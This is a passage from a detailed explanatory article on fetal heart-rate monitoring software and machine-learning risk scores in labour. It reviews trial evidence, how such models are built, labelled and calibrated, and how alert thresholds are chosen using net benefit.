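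Metabolic acidosis occurred in 5 of 360 babies when staff had the score and 16 of 360 when they did not. The caesarean rate was 13.9% with the score and 22.5% without it, and the rate of neonatal intensive-care admission was 1.9% with it and 5.8% without. Ignatov and Lutomski called the trial preliminary. The control arm's acidosis rate of 4.4% was more than seven times that in the Omniview-SisPorto trial, so the women or their care probably differed a good deal from those in the British hospitals. Eleven fewer cases at one hospital is also little evidence for such a large effect.

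Campanile, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2018), in *Intrapartum cardiotocography with and without computer analysis*, combined the three trials and obtained a relative risk of metabolic acidosis of 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 1.40. A hospital that would have 18 cases a year without alerts could expect 13 with them if the central estimate were right, but the interval is compatible with anything from 7 to 25. Because that range includes both a large benefit and appreciable harm, the result does not show that alerts make no difference.

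The estimate of 0.72 looks odd beside the raw counts. There were 169 cases among babies in the alert arms and 169 among those in the control arms, which were almost equal in size. The explanation lies in how the analysis weights the trials. Campanile and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial. Each trial's weight is:

weight = 1 / (*v* + *τ*²)

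Here *v* is the uncertainty (variance) in one trial's result on a logarithmic scale, which shrinks as the trial has more cases, and *τ*² is the estimated variance of the true effect between trials. When the trials disagree strongly, *τ*² is large and swamps *v*, so small trials count for nearly as much as large ones. These three did disagree strongly: the analysis attributed 74% of the variation in their results to real differences and only the rest to chance. A common-effect model sets *τ*² to zero. Recalculating from the published counts gives the following weights:

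| Trial | Acidosis with alerts | Acidosis without alerts | Relative risk | Weight, random effects | Weight, common effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFANT | 148 of 23,263 | 131 of 23,351 | 1.13 | 44% | 84% |
| Omniview-SisPorto | 16 of 3,957 | 22 of 3,759 | 0.69 | 33% | 11% |
| Bulgarian trial | 5 of 360 | 16 of 360 | 0.31 | 23% | 5% |

INFANT, the largest trial, has less than half the weight in Campanile and colleagues' model, although they write that it largely determines the statistics. The Bulgarian trial has almost a quarter of the weight but only 1.3% of the women. The common-effect model gives a relative risk of 1.01, with an interval of about 0.81 to 1.25.

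That model assumes that three different programs had exactly the same effect, which is unlikely. Even so, 1.01 is probably the better guide for a hospital like those in the British trials. Neither model corrects for missing acidosis data. INFANT had no usable result for about 41% of its babies, and the pooled analysis counts all of them as unaffected.

### Hospitals that compared results before and after

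Some hospitals have reported much better results after installing an alert system. Devoe cites a very large study of Omniview-SisPorto at a Portuguese referral hospital, where both HIE and caesareans fell significantly over 14 years. (Devoe also writes that no large randomised trial has tested the system, which overlooks the one by Nunes and colleagues.)

*Reducing primary cesarean delivery rate* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,760 births before a Taiwanese maternity hospital introduced a "smart intrapartum surveillance system" with 1,888 births afterwards. Among low-risk women having their first baby, the caesarean rate fell from 31.0% (118 of 381) to 23.3% (101 of 433). The study reports a relative risk of 0.75 with a confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.80, which is too narrow for these counts. They give an interval of about 0.60 to 0.95, which still suggests a real fall.

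Fetal heart-rate alerts probably contributed little to the drop in caesareans. The Taiwanese system also tracked the mother's vital signs and the progress of labour, using newer criteria that allow labour to go more slowly before staff call it stalled. Caesareans for stalled labour fell from 20.7% to 12.9% of these women, which accounts for the entire drop. No other reason for a caesarean became significantly less common. The average time from admission to birth rose from 9.2 to 12.3 hours, as expected if staff were waiting longer. The babies did no worse on the measures reported, but with only 12 serious adverse outcomes before and 13 after, the study could not have detected a modest change in safety.

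A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes at the hospital. Over 14 years, staff, training, guidelines and patients all change. A hospital may also install a system because it has just had a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Severe brain injuries reported to MNSI in England fell by almost half in four years, so a hospital that bought any new equipment during that period could easily have seen an improvement afterwards.

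The Omniview-SisPorto trial shows how misleading such a comparison can be. The acidosis rate in the alert arm was 0.40%, which is 86% lower than the 2.8% in the earlier study. But the control arm, which had no alerts, had a rate of 0.58%, so most of the apparent improvement was not due to the alerts. In INFANT, deaths in both arms were also far below the rate that the researchers had expected from earlier figures.

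### Why the alerts made so little difference

A panel reviewed 71 babies in INFANT with severe adverse outcomes and judged that poor care had probably contributed in 14 of 35 cases with alerts and 13 of 36 without. According to Brocklehurst and colleagues, most of the preventable cases seemed to involve poor decisions after staff had recognised the abnormality. If so, staff in those cases would have learned nothing new from a better alert. The median time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes in both arms, which fits this explanation, although some of those red alerts were false and did not require delivery.

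The software also misread many of the same 71 cases. Steer, Kovar and colleagues (2018), in *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*, rated its reading as completely valid in only 24 of them. In 28 cases they scored it 6 or less out of 10, mainly because it had failed to recognise decelerations (15 cases), reduced variability (seven) or overly frequent contractions (five). The software therefore often failed to improve recognition in the labours where it mattered most, which weakens the paper's conclusion that better recognition is not enough to reduce poor care. INFANT is good evidence that this program did not help, but it is weaker evidence against a program that reads traces accurately.

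It is also unclear how much software would help even if it copied human reading accurately. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that all three systems used features chosen by hand, generally to follow international guidelines for reading a CTG, and cite a review that likened such software to a "second evaluator with similar instructions". Because software doesn't tire, it could still catch things that busy staff overlook, which was the hope behind INFANT, but it would have the same gaps as the guidelines. INFANT's alerts also didn't account for how long labour had lasted, how fast it was progressing or whether there was meconium (the baby's first stool) in the fluid, all of which can change how staff interpret the same recording.

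Devoe offers a different explanation for INFANT's result. The same midwives and doctors looked after women in both arms, so they may have learned from the alerts and read the control recordings better. Being observed may also have made them more careful. Either effect would shrink the difference between the arms. Brocklehurst and colleagues had anticipated the learning problem but thought that some clinicians are poor at recognising patterns and would still need the software. The lower rate of yellow alerts in the alert arm suggests that care still differed between the arms, so learning is unlikely to have erased the whole effect. A trial that randomised whole hospitals would largely avoid the problem, though it would need more women.

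Even INFANT was too small to settle the question for the most serious outcomes. For a trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of women needed in each arm is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions affected without and with alerts. In INFANT's control arm, 0.9 babies per 1,000 needed cooling. To detect a 30% reduction from that rate, a trial would need about 165,000 women in each arm, seven times as many as INFANT had. But rarity cannot explain the result for INFANT's combined outcome, which was more than twice as common as the researchers had assumed and still had a risk ratio of almost exactly 1.

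The CTG also limits how well any alert can work. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that some babies with HIE show no sign of oxygen shortage on the recording as people currently read it. In a public collection of 552 Czech recordings, 44 babies had a cord pH below 7.05, but three experts classified 115 recordings as pathological and another 275 as suspicious. Software that matched these experts perfectly would classify most of these labours as suspicious or pathological.

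Models trained directly on babies' outcomes might find patterns that experts miss, and the Oxford system has outperformed clinicians in retrospective comparisons. INFANT's software had also done better than routine care on stored recordings before the trial.

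## Producing a risk score that can be read throughout labour

Unlike the software in those trials, a machine-learning model learns its rule from thousands of stored recordings, and it usually outputs a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.6 can mean quite different things in different models, depending on what the researchers trained each model to predict, which part of labour their recordings came from and how many of the babies were unwell.

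### From signal to score

The monitor supplies four heart-rate values a second, which need cleaning before a model can use them. In their 2026 Californian study of HIE, Vargas-Calixto and colleagues used commercial software that marked noisy stretches as gaps and filled any gap shorter than 15 seconds with a straight line. A neural network then labelled each stretch as baseline, acceleration or deceleration and picked out the contractions. The researchers cut the recording into 20-minute epochs, discarded any epoch with more than 20% of its signal missing, and calculated 40 features for each remaining epoch. These included features familiar from the guidelines, such as the number of late decelerations, and features that are impossible to judge by eye, such as approximate entropy, which measures how irregular the signal is.

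Features make a score easier to explain, but they limit the model to measurements that someone has thought of. In *Multimodal Convolutional Neural Networks to Detect Fetal Compromise During Labor and Delivery*, Petrozziello, Redman and colleagues (2019), working in Oxford, instead gave the signals themselves to a neural network. They averaged each signal over four-second intervals, so an hour became 900 heart-rate values and 900 contraction values. Each signal went through its own convolutional network, which slides short filters along the data to detect recurring shapes. Ten more numbers, showing how much of the heart-rate signal was valid in successive 15-minute windows, adjusted the weight given to the heart-rate network's output. A final layer converted the result into a score.

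The researchers replaced the contraction signal with zeros in 76% of recordings because it was too poor to use. In those recordings, the network could not distinguish late decelerations from early ones, because the two differ in their timing relative to the contraction.

### Scoring with only past data

A live score can use only what the monitor has recorded so far. Researchers working with stored recordings can break this rule by accident. Filling a gap in the signal with a straight line, for example, requires the first value after the gap, which a live system does not have until the signal returns. Subtracting a woman's average over the whole labour uses data from hours that have not happened yet. Selecting "the last hour before birth" requires knowing when the birth will be. A model that depends on any of these steps may do worse on a ward than it did in the study.

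The length of the epochs and the gap between their starting points determine how often a new score appears. For a labour of *L* minutes, with epochs of *w* minutes that start every *s* minutes:

number of scores = (*L* − *w*) / *s* + 1

The Californian epochs do not overlap, so a ten-hour labour gives 30 scores. OxSys 1.5, an earlier Oxford prototype, uses 15-minute windows that start every five minutes, which gives 118 scores. The overlap shortens the wait for the next score, but neighbouring windows share ten minutes of signal. Two high scores in a row from OxSys are therefore much weaker confirmation than two from separate epochs, because the shared signal may have produced both.

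Another option is to keep all the earlier data and let the window grow. *Rapid detection of fetal compromise using input length invariant deep learning* (Mendis, Palaniswami and colleagues, 2024) compared the options on the last hour of the 552 Czech recordings, with the false-positive rate set at 15% of recordings each time. It counted a baby as compromised if cord pH was below 7.05.

| Method | Compromised babies detected | Average time to detection, from the start of the hour |
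|---|---|---|
| 15-minute windows, every 5 minutes | 49.5% | 41 minutes |
| Window growing by 5 minutes at a time | 56.5% | 45 minutes |
| Whole hour at once | 57.5% | 60 minutes |

The growing window detected almost as many babies as a single reading of the whole hour, and did so 15 minutes sooner. Detection still came only about 15 minutes before the end of the recording, and the percentages are based on just 40 compromised babies.

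### What the model learns to predict

Most researchers train their models to predict the baby's condition at birth. Petrozziello and colleagues used a cord pH below 7.05 as the target and trained their best network on the last 60 minutes of each recording. In 4,429 births held back for testing, it detected 53% of the acidaemic babies at a false-positive rate of 15%. Staff, judged by their decisions to deliver for suspected compromise, had detected 31% at a similar false-positive rate. The test left out babies with a pH between 7.05 and 7.15, who are probably the hardest to classify.

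The Oxford network detected about 20% of babies who were severely compromised but not acidaemic, compared with 33% for staff and 45% for OxSys, which uses the whole recording and clinical risk factors. A high score from the network means that the past hour resembles the last hour before the birth of an acidaemic baby, so it is not a general measure of danger.

Later models of this kind have performed similarly. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen affected case higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The Oxford network achieved 0.76, and *DeepCTG 2.0* (2025) achieved 0.74 to 0.83 for severe acidaemia, depending on the hospital.

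The definition of a bad outcome matters as much as the design of the network. Chiou, Young-Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of ML Models for Cardiotocography Interpretation*, got more consistent results when they defined the outcome by cord pH than by the Apgar score, which staff use to rate a newborn's condition within minutes of birth. Breda, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Fetal Acidemia Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined it as a pH below 7.20 or an Apgar score below 7 at one minute. At least 7% of newborns meet the pH criterion alone, and most of them are well. Varisco and colleagues note that researchers sometimes choose a loose cut-off such as 7.15 to get more cases to train on, although it has little clinical relevance.

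An outcome label also describes a whole labour. If a fetus copes for eight hours and runs short of oxygen in the ninth, a model trained on every epoch is given eight hours of healthy signal labelled as compromised. When a timely caesarean saves a baby, a dangerous recording is labelled healthy.

Labels are also scarce. The Californian hospitals tested blood only when staff suspected a problem, so 139,512 of the 171,246 healthy babies had no measurement. A model trained only on babies with a blood test would therefore learn what "healthy" looks like from unusually worrying recordings. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Fetal Heart Rate Outperforms a Foundation Model*, Vargas-Calixto, Nateghi and colleagues try to overcome the shortage by training a model to learn the general structure of the signal from unlabelled recordings.

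Experts can label much shorter stretches of a recording. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study*, divided recordings from 22,522 deliveries at 14 South Korean hospitals into five-minute segments. Two obstetricians labelled each segment normal or abnormal, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The network's AUC was 0.880 on held-back deliveries from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and similar at three other hospitals. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 19% of normal segments, or about two an hour.

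A high score from the Korean model means that obstetricians would probably call those five minutes of the recording abnormal. That judgement is only weakly related to the baby's condition. In the development data, the average five-minute Apgar score was 8.7 in the abnormal group and 8.9 in the normal group, although intubation was more common in the abnormal group (10.5% versus 5.9%). The obstetricians also counted variable decelerations as abnormal, so an English ward using this model would get high scores for some recordings that NICE grades as white.

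A third approach can be trained on healthy fetuses alone. The Eindhoven method, described in *Artificial intelligence based cardiotocogram assessment during labor* (2024), used data from 548 healthy fetuses to model how the heart rate responds to contractions. For each new fetus, it predicts the next response from the contractions and that fetus's earlier responses. A large difference between the predicted and actual heart rate suggests that something is wrong. The method uses only past and present data, so it could run during labour.

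Three gynaecologists marked normal, suspicious and pathological segments in 43 other recordings, and they could see the whole recording and the baby's outcome as they did so. The method distinguished normal from pathological segments with an AUC of 0.96. That figure excludes the suspicious segments, where staff most need help. The result shows that the method can find episodes that experts consider abnormal. The study could not test whether it can find babies who will be born in poor condition, because the researchers chose only recordings of babies who were healthy at birth. An unusual response could also have a harmless cause, such as a slipped sensor.

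Silva, Joiner and colleagues, in *Longitudinal fetal heart rate analysis identifies neonates with metabolic acidemia* (2026), also looked for unusual patterns, but over the whole of labour. They compared 22 acidaemic newborns who needed cooling treatment for brain injury with 22 acidaemic newborns who did not. Their model classified 73.3% of 90-minute windows as abnormal in the first group and 4.9% in the second, although cord pH did not differ significantly between the groups. This supports the idea that the duration of an abnormality matters. However, the study was small, and the researchers chose the 90-minute window by lengthening it until the model performed best, so such a wide gap may not be found in other babies. A ward could follow the percentage of abnormal windows during labour, but would have to wait 90 minutes for the first window.

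Suppose variable decelerations recur for an hour and the baby is later born with a pH of 7.22. A good outcome model should give that hour a low score, while the Korean model should give it a high one. The Eindhoven score would depend on whether healthy fetuses respond to similar contractions in the same way. All three could be working correctly, so a higher AUC does not make one of them the better choice for a ward.

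### Why a model of the last hour can mislead earlier

The Oxford network was less accurate when the researchers trained and tested it on the first stage of labour alone. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, since a fetus that runs short of oxygen at the end may have been well five hours earlier. A ward would have a further problem if it took a model trained on the last hour and ran it from the start of labour, because normal recordings also change as labour progresses.

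Vargas-Calixto, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Dependent Association Between Cardiotocographic Features and Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy*, measured 88 features over the last 12 hours of about 25,000 vaginal births. All 88 changed as delivery approached, but only 40 were associated with acidaemia or HIE. For 26 of those 40, the association was stronger once the researchers accounted for the time left before delivery.

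One of the 26 was the total time spent in decelerations. Three hours before birth, a threshold of 250 seconds per 20-minute epoch separated the healthy babies from those with HIE, but one hour before birth it was no longer useful, presumably because healthy fetuses also have more decelerations by then. A model trained only on the last hour could learn to treat that many decelerations as normal and give a falsely low score earlier in labour.

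By contrast, the irregularity of the heart rate within decelerations rose over time in healthy fetuses but stayed much the same in the others, so the two groups became harder to tell apart as birth approached. The best threshold for separating them hardly changed, but it worked much better early in labour. A model trained on the last hour would probably give this feature little weight, even though it could help early on, when staff have the most time to act.

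Time to delivery is no use to a live model, because nobody knows it until the baby is born. In their 2026 study, Vargas-Calixto and colleagues looked for a substitute among four measures available during labour: time since labour began, total time spent in contractions, total time spent in decelerations, and the current rate of contractions. They compared them using normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that a feature removes:

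normalised mutual information = [*H*(outcome) − *H*(outcome | feature)] / *H*(outcome)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the vertical bar means "once the feature is known". The value is 0 if the feature gives no information about the outcome and 1 if it determines the outcome completely. The researchers then calculated how much information a feature adds when the time measure is already known.

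Every substitute helped, but time since labour began and total contraction time helped most, improving the ten most informative baseline features by more than 20%. They also worked for caesarean births, where staff decide when labour ends. The researchers recommend time since labour began because it is simpler to track and because total contraction time depends on a contraction signal that is often poor. *Accounting for Time From Labor Onset Improves the Detection of Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy* (Vargas-Calixto, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added this measure to a classifier.

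The start of labour is not always clear. The researchers defined it as regular contractions plus either ruptured membranes, a cervix more than 4 cm open or a recorded change in the cervix, and they excluded women whose starting time they could not determine. A ward cannot exclude a woman who arrives late in labour, so its system must be able to produce a score without a starting time.

Long labours are also riskier in themselves. The median labour lasted 19 hours for babies with HIE and 9 hours for healthy babies without a blood test. A model that includes time could therefore raise the score just because the labour is long. The higher score might be a justified estimate of risk, but staff could mistake the rise for a change in the fetus's condition.

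### Poor recordings

Researchers often discard recordings with a lot of missing signal, up to 35% of them in some studies. This would matter less if signal loss were unrelated to the baby's condition. In *Impact of missing electronic fetal monitoring signals on perinatal asphyxia* (2025), Karmakar, Mendis and colleagues screened 36,792 labours at a Melbourne hospital and analysed the last hour of 32,242. They defined asphyxia broadly, to include death, brain injury, very low Apgar scores or a cord pH below 7.05, and found it in 860 babies (2.7%).

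The odds of asphyxia were 1.58 times as high when more than 30% of the heart-rate signal was missing (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.20), after adjustment for other differences between the women. The odds in the fifth of recordings with the most missing signal were 2.21 times those in the fifth with the least. Mendis and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Czech recordings, where 59% of the normal recordings had less than 20% of their signal missing, compared with 32% of the compromised ones.

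Signal loss may not be a sign of asphyxia in its own right. The Melbourne researchers also split the recordings into those with a high level of missing signal or maternal heart rate and all the others. Women in the first group had more instrumental births (34%, compared with 20%) and far fewer caesareans. Many of them had probably spent more of that hour pushing, when sensors slip and the fetus is under the most strain. The study did not separate signal lost during pushing from signal lost earlier. The unadjusted difference in asphyxia was also small, at 3.2% of babies in the first group and 2.6% in the second.

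A researcher who discards poor recordings leaves out labours with a somewhat higher risk, so the model is developed without them. Discarding single epochs causes a similar problem. In the 2025 Californian study, the number of usable epochs fell sharply in the last hour before birth, so a live system with the same quality rule would often have no score during that hour. The system should show that the score is missing, because staff could take a blank or an old low score as reassurance.

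When the Oxford network scored recordings with poorer signal, it classified more of them as high-risk, whether or not the baby was compromised. Keeping the false-positive rate at 15% required a different threshold for each level of signal quality. Staff may not realise that poor signal is affecting the score, because monitors smooth the displayed line and hide many short gaps. Karmakar and colleagues suggest displaying a running total of missing signal, updated about every 15 minutes.

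A wrong signal is more dangerous than a missing one. If the monitor counts each beat twice, a fetal heart rate of 70 appears as a healthy 140. If it misses every other beat, a healthy 140 appears as an alarming 70. For *CleanCTG*, Wong, Albert and Jones (2025) had clinicians check 10,190 minutes of recordings made before labour. Doubling and halving errors affected only about 0.3% of the minutes, but the mother's heart rate appeared in 6.6% and signal was missing in 25.5%. Karmakar and colleagues cite a review of 117 deaths reported to the US Food and Drug Administration, 40% of which probably involved confusion between the mother's heartbeat and the baby's.

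Wong and colleagues trained a model to detect such errors by adding artificial ones to clean recordings. In the minutes that clinicians had checked, its sensitivity was 83% and its specificity 94%. The model also replaces the corrupted signal with an estimate of the true one, which could prevent some false alarms. But if the monitor has followed the mother's pulse for ten minutes, a risk model could give the reconstructed signal a low score when nobody knows what the fetal heart was doing. It is safer to withhold the score whenever the monitor's coincidence alarm shows that the maternal and fetal readings match.

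### Why a score of 0.6 is not a 60% risk

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of the outcome. For example, about 60% of the epochs that score about 0.6 should come from labours that end in fetal compromise. A model can rank recordings well without being calibrated, and a model trained in the usual way on a rare outcome will almost certainly be uncalibrated.

Only about 4% of the babies in the Oxford training data were compromised, so a network that called every baby healthy would have been right 96% of the time. To prevent this, Petrozziello and colleagues made an error on a compromised baby count as much as 24 errors on healthy ones. The network therefore learned as if half of all babies were compromised. The true risk can be recovered using odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

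true odds = odds from the score × (odds of the outcome on the ward / odds in training)

A score of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5. Balanced training sets the baseline odds of compromise at 1. If 4% of babies on the ward are compromised, the baseline odds there are 1 to 24, so the true odds at this score are 1.5/24 and the true risk is about 6%. The table shows the same calculation for other scores, and for an outcome as rare as HIE in California. The calculation assumes the score would be calibrated if half of all babies were affected.

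| Score after balanced training | True risk if 4% of babies are affected | True risk if 0.17% are affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.17% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 0.26% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 14% |

Even a study that reports good calibration may have tested it on an artificial mix of babies. *Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Acidemia Using Electronic Fetal Monitoring Recording Parameters* describes a Spanish model that only slightly overestimated the risk at scores above 0.4, but a third of the study's 378 babies had a pH below 7.10. On a ward where a more typical 2% do, a score of 0.6 would again mean a risk of about 6%.

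Park and colleagues did not rebalance their data, and their scores matched the observed frequencies fairly well, though high scores were too high at one hospital. A score of 0.6 from their model means roughly a 60% probability that obstetricians would call the segment abnormal.

Staff also can't add up the risks from successive epochs, because every score estimates the same outcome. If each of the 30 epochs in a ten-hour labour has a calibrated risk of 2%, the chance of compromise is still about 2%. Treating the epochs as independent would wrongly give 45%.

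A hospital can recalibrate a model by running it on unselected labours and fitting a curve from the scores to the observed outcomes. It should check the results separately for early and late labour, and for good and poor signal, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall figures. Recalibrating for HIE takes a lot of data because 10,000 labours would include only about 17 cases at the Californian rate. If the curve always rises, the scores stay in the same order, so the same labours trigger alerts as long as the hospital converts the threshold too. A threshold of 0.6 carried over from the old scale would miss most of them.

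## Choosing the score at which to alert

A lower threshold catches more of the babies who are short of oxygen but also produces more alerts for babies who are well. No threshold avoids both missed cases and false alerts, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding, knowingly or not, how many false alerts to accept to catch one more baby who is short of oxygen.

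### What each extra detection costs

Mendis and colleagues measured this trade-off for FHR-LINet, their model with a growing window, by lowering its threshold in steps. The table applies their detection rates to 10,000 labours, assuming 5 in every 1,000 end in fetal compromise. This gives 50 compromised babies and 9,950 others.

| False-positive rate (labours) | Sensitivity | Compromised babies detected | False alerts | Positive predictive value | False alerts per extra baby detected |
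|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.5% | 13.8 | 498 | 2.7% | 36 |
| 10% | 45.0% | 22.5 | 995 | 2.2% | 57 |
| 15% | 56.5% | 28.3 | 1,493 | 1.9% | 87 |
| 20% | 65.0% | 32.5 | 1,990 | 1.6% | 117 |

Each step down adds about 498 false alerts but finds fewer new cases than the step before. The threshold should be chosen using the last column. A ward willing to accept 80 false alerts per extra detection should stop at a false-positive rate of 10%, because the final step, to 20%, adds 117 false alerts for each extra baby detected. The average at 20% is lower, at 61 false alerts per detection, because it includes the earlier steps, which found more cases.

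If *c* is the share of labours that end in compromise, the cost of a step is:

extra false alerts per extra detection = [(1 − *c*) / *c*] × (rise in false-positive rate / rise in sensitivity)

The first factor depends only on how rare the outcome is. It is 199 at 5 cases per 1,000 and 49 at 20 per 1,000, so the step from 5% to 10% would add 57 false alerts per extra detection at the lower rate and 14 at the higher. In the Czech recordings that Mendis and colleagues used, 40 of 552 babies were compromised, and the same step added fewer than four false alerts per extra detection. A threshold can therefore produce many more false alerts per detection on a ward than in a study, even if the model performs equally well in both.

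The exact figures are uncertain. With only 40 compromised babies, the last step depends on three or four of them, and sensitivity at the 20% setting had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across repeated runs. The researchers also set each threshold on the same held-back recordings they used to measure detection, so a threshold fixed in advance might give a different false-positive rate. Their outcome was a cord pH below 7.05, which is usually more common than 5 in 1,000, and the model may not detect rarer, more severe compromise equally well. The rates cover one hour of recording, and a model that ran for ten hours at the same threshold would have more chances to raise a false alert. The rise in false alerts for each extra case detected is more dependable than the exact figures, because a model that ranks recordings well finds the clearest cases first.

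### Thresholds chosen without weighing harm

Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index gives the two rates equal weight, but maximising it amounts to treating a missed case as (1 − *c*)/*c* times as bad as a false alert, where *c* is the prevalence (Smits, 2010, *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*). That ratio is 199 at 5 cases per 1,000, and about 570 for HIE at the Californian rate.

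As the alert threshold is lowered, the index rises until one more percentage point of false positives adds less than one point of sensitivity. When compromise is rare, a percentage point of false positives represents far more labours than a point of sensitivity. Among FHR-LINet's four settings, the index is highest at the 20% false-positive rate, and it was still rising there.

A ward might consider a missed case 199 times as bad as a false alert. But the index implies that this ratio should halve if the outcome becomes twice as common, which would be odd. Smits accepts that the index can suit screening for a rare condition when a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. The nearest equivalent in labour is an alert that brings a midwife to look at the recording, not one that leads to a caesarean.

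Youden's index can give a threshold far from the one doctors want, as an example from outside obstetrics shows. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* compares thresholds for giving hospital patients treatment to prevent blood clots. Youden's index put the threshold at a risk of 0.9%, which made 35% of patients high-risk. The threshold calculated from doctors' survey answers was 5.4%, which made fewer than 4% of patients high-risk. The risk that individual doctors considered high ranged from 1% to 10%.

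Minimising the total number of errors leads to too few alerts, because it treats a missed case and a false alert as equally bad. In the Oxford records that Campbell and colleagues used, staff made 3,047 errors in 22,833 labours by this count. If they had never intervened for suspected compromise, and the babies' outcomes had stayed the same, they would have made 101 errors, one for each severely compromised baby.

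Another common approach is to fix the false-positive rate. The Oxford neural network's developers reported its sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 15%, close to the rate for staff, which made the two easy to compare. That doesn't show that 15% is acceptable on a ward. With 3,000 monitored births a year, it means about 450 false alerts, and whether that many is acceptable depends on how many babies the alerts help.

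The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per labour or per epoch. If a system scored 30 independent epochs in each labour, flagging just 0.54% of unaffected epochs would produce an alert in 15% of unaffected labours. Successive epochs resemble each other, so the per-epoch rate that corresponds to 15% of labours is actually higher, and a persistence rule changes it again. A hospital has to find this rate by running the complete system on whole labours.

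A ward can instead start from the number of alerts its staff can handle. Suppose the unit with 3,000 monitored births decides that staff can respond properly to one alert a day. If each flagged labour produces one alert, the system can flag 365 labours a year, or about 12%. The unit can run the model on past recordings, rank the labours by their highest score and set the threshold at the lowest score in the top 12%. This method needs no outcome data, which is an advantage when HIE occurs only a few times a year.

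A cap on alerts reflects staffing rather than the babies' risk. If the unit began to admit more high-risk women, it would have to raise the threshold to keep to one alert a day, just as more babies needed help. Capacity still matters, because a midwife answering a false alert may be late for a real one. A cap works better as an upper limit on the alerts from a threshold chosen for other reasons.

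### Weighing the harms directly

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, argue that a threshold should come from the consequences of acting and not acting. If the score is a calibrated risk, the threshold that minimises expected harm is:

*p* = harm of acting needlessly / (harm of acting needlessly + benefit of acting when needed)

They illustrate this with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, measuring harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. They put this at 95% when doctors miss a cancer, 15% when doctors detect one and 5% when doctors operate on a benign tumour. Detecting a cancer therefore has a benefit of 80 percentage points (95 − 15), and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. A threshold chosen to minimise errors would have been 31%, at which the model's sensitivity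 was 88% instead of 98%.

Nobody has comparable figures for every action in labour, but staff and parents can say how many needless alerts they would accept for one useful one. If they would accept 99, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for an upper and a lower limit, because a single figure would suggest more certainty than anyone has. In the FHR-LINet example, every answer from 57 to 86 leads to the same setting, so a rough answer may be enough.

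Net benefit uses the same reasoning to compare whole systems:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

- *n* is the number of labours.
- TP, the true positives, is the number of labours in which an alert preceded fetal compromise, so TP/*n* is the share of all labours with a correct alert.
- FP, the false positives, is the number of labours with an alert but no compromise.
- *p* is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile.
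- *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds at that risk, which converts false alerts into the same unit as true ones. At a *p* of 1% it is 1/99, so 99 false alerts cancel out one true alert.

A net benefit of 0.001 is therefore as good as detecting one more compromised baby in every 1,000 labours with no false alerts. Never alerting has a net benefit of zero. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* explains that the highest possible value is the share of cases with the outcome, which only a perfect model could reach.

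The formula requires the true proportion of affected babies. Researchers studying a rare outcome often include extra cases, and according to *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, they must then reweight the results to match the population. Without reweighting, most fetal-monitoring studies would make false alerts look much rarer than they are.

### The Oxford figures

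Campbell and colleagues compared the staff's alerts with those of a simulated tool that combines the CTG with clinical risk factors. They counted operative births for presumed compromise as the staff's alerts. The tool's assumed sensitivity of 55% and specificity of 90% came from preliminary simulations on more than 60,000 past births, so nobody has observed these results on a ward.

| | Staff | Simulated tool |
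|---|---|---|
| Severely compromised babies flagged (of 101) | 38 | 56 |
| Other babies flagged (of 22,732) | 2,984 | 2,273 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 79 | 41 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 labours if *p* = 0.5% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 labours if *p* = 1% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 labours if *p* = 2% | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 labours if *p* = 5% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

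Net benefit is zero when (1 − *p*)/*p* equals FP/TP, where *p* is the threshold probability. This break-even harm ratio is 79 for the staff and 41 for the simulated tool. The staff's alerts therefore did more good than harm only if the benefit of one correct alert outweighed the harm of 79 needless operative births. The corresponding threshold probabilities equal the positive predictive values, 1.3% for the staff and 2.4% for the tool. The staff's true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because some of the 2,984 births were not needless.

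The simulated tool is better at every value of *p*, because it flags more compromised babies and fewer healthy ones. Campbell and colleagues write that the gain in specificity has the greater impact. It does affect more women, since 711 would avoid a needless alert, while 18 more compromised babies would be correctly flagged. The two gains add equally to net benefit if one more correct alert is worth as much as avoiding about 40 false ones. If a correct alert is worth more than that, the 18 extra correct alerts add more.

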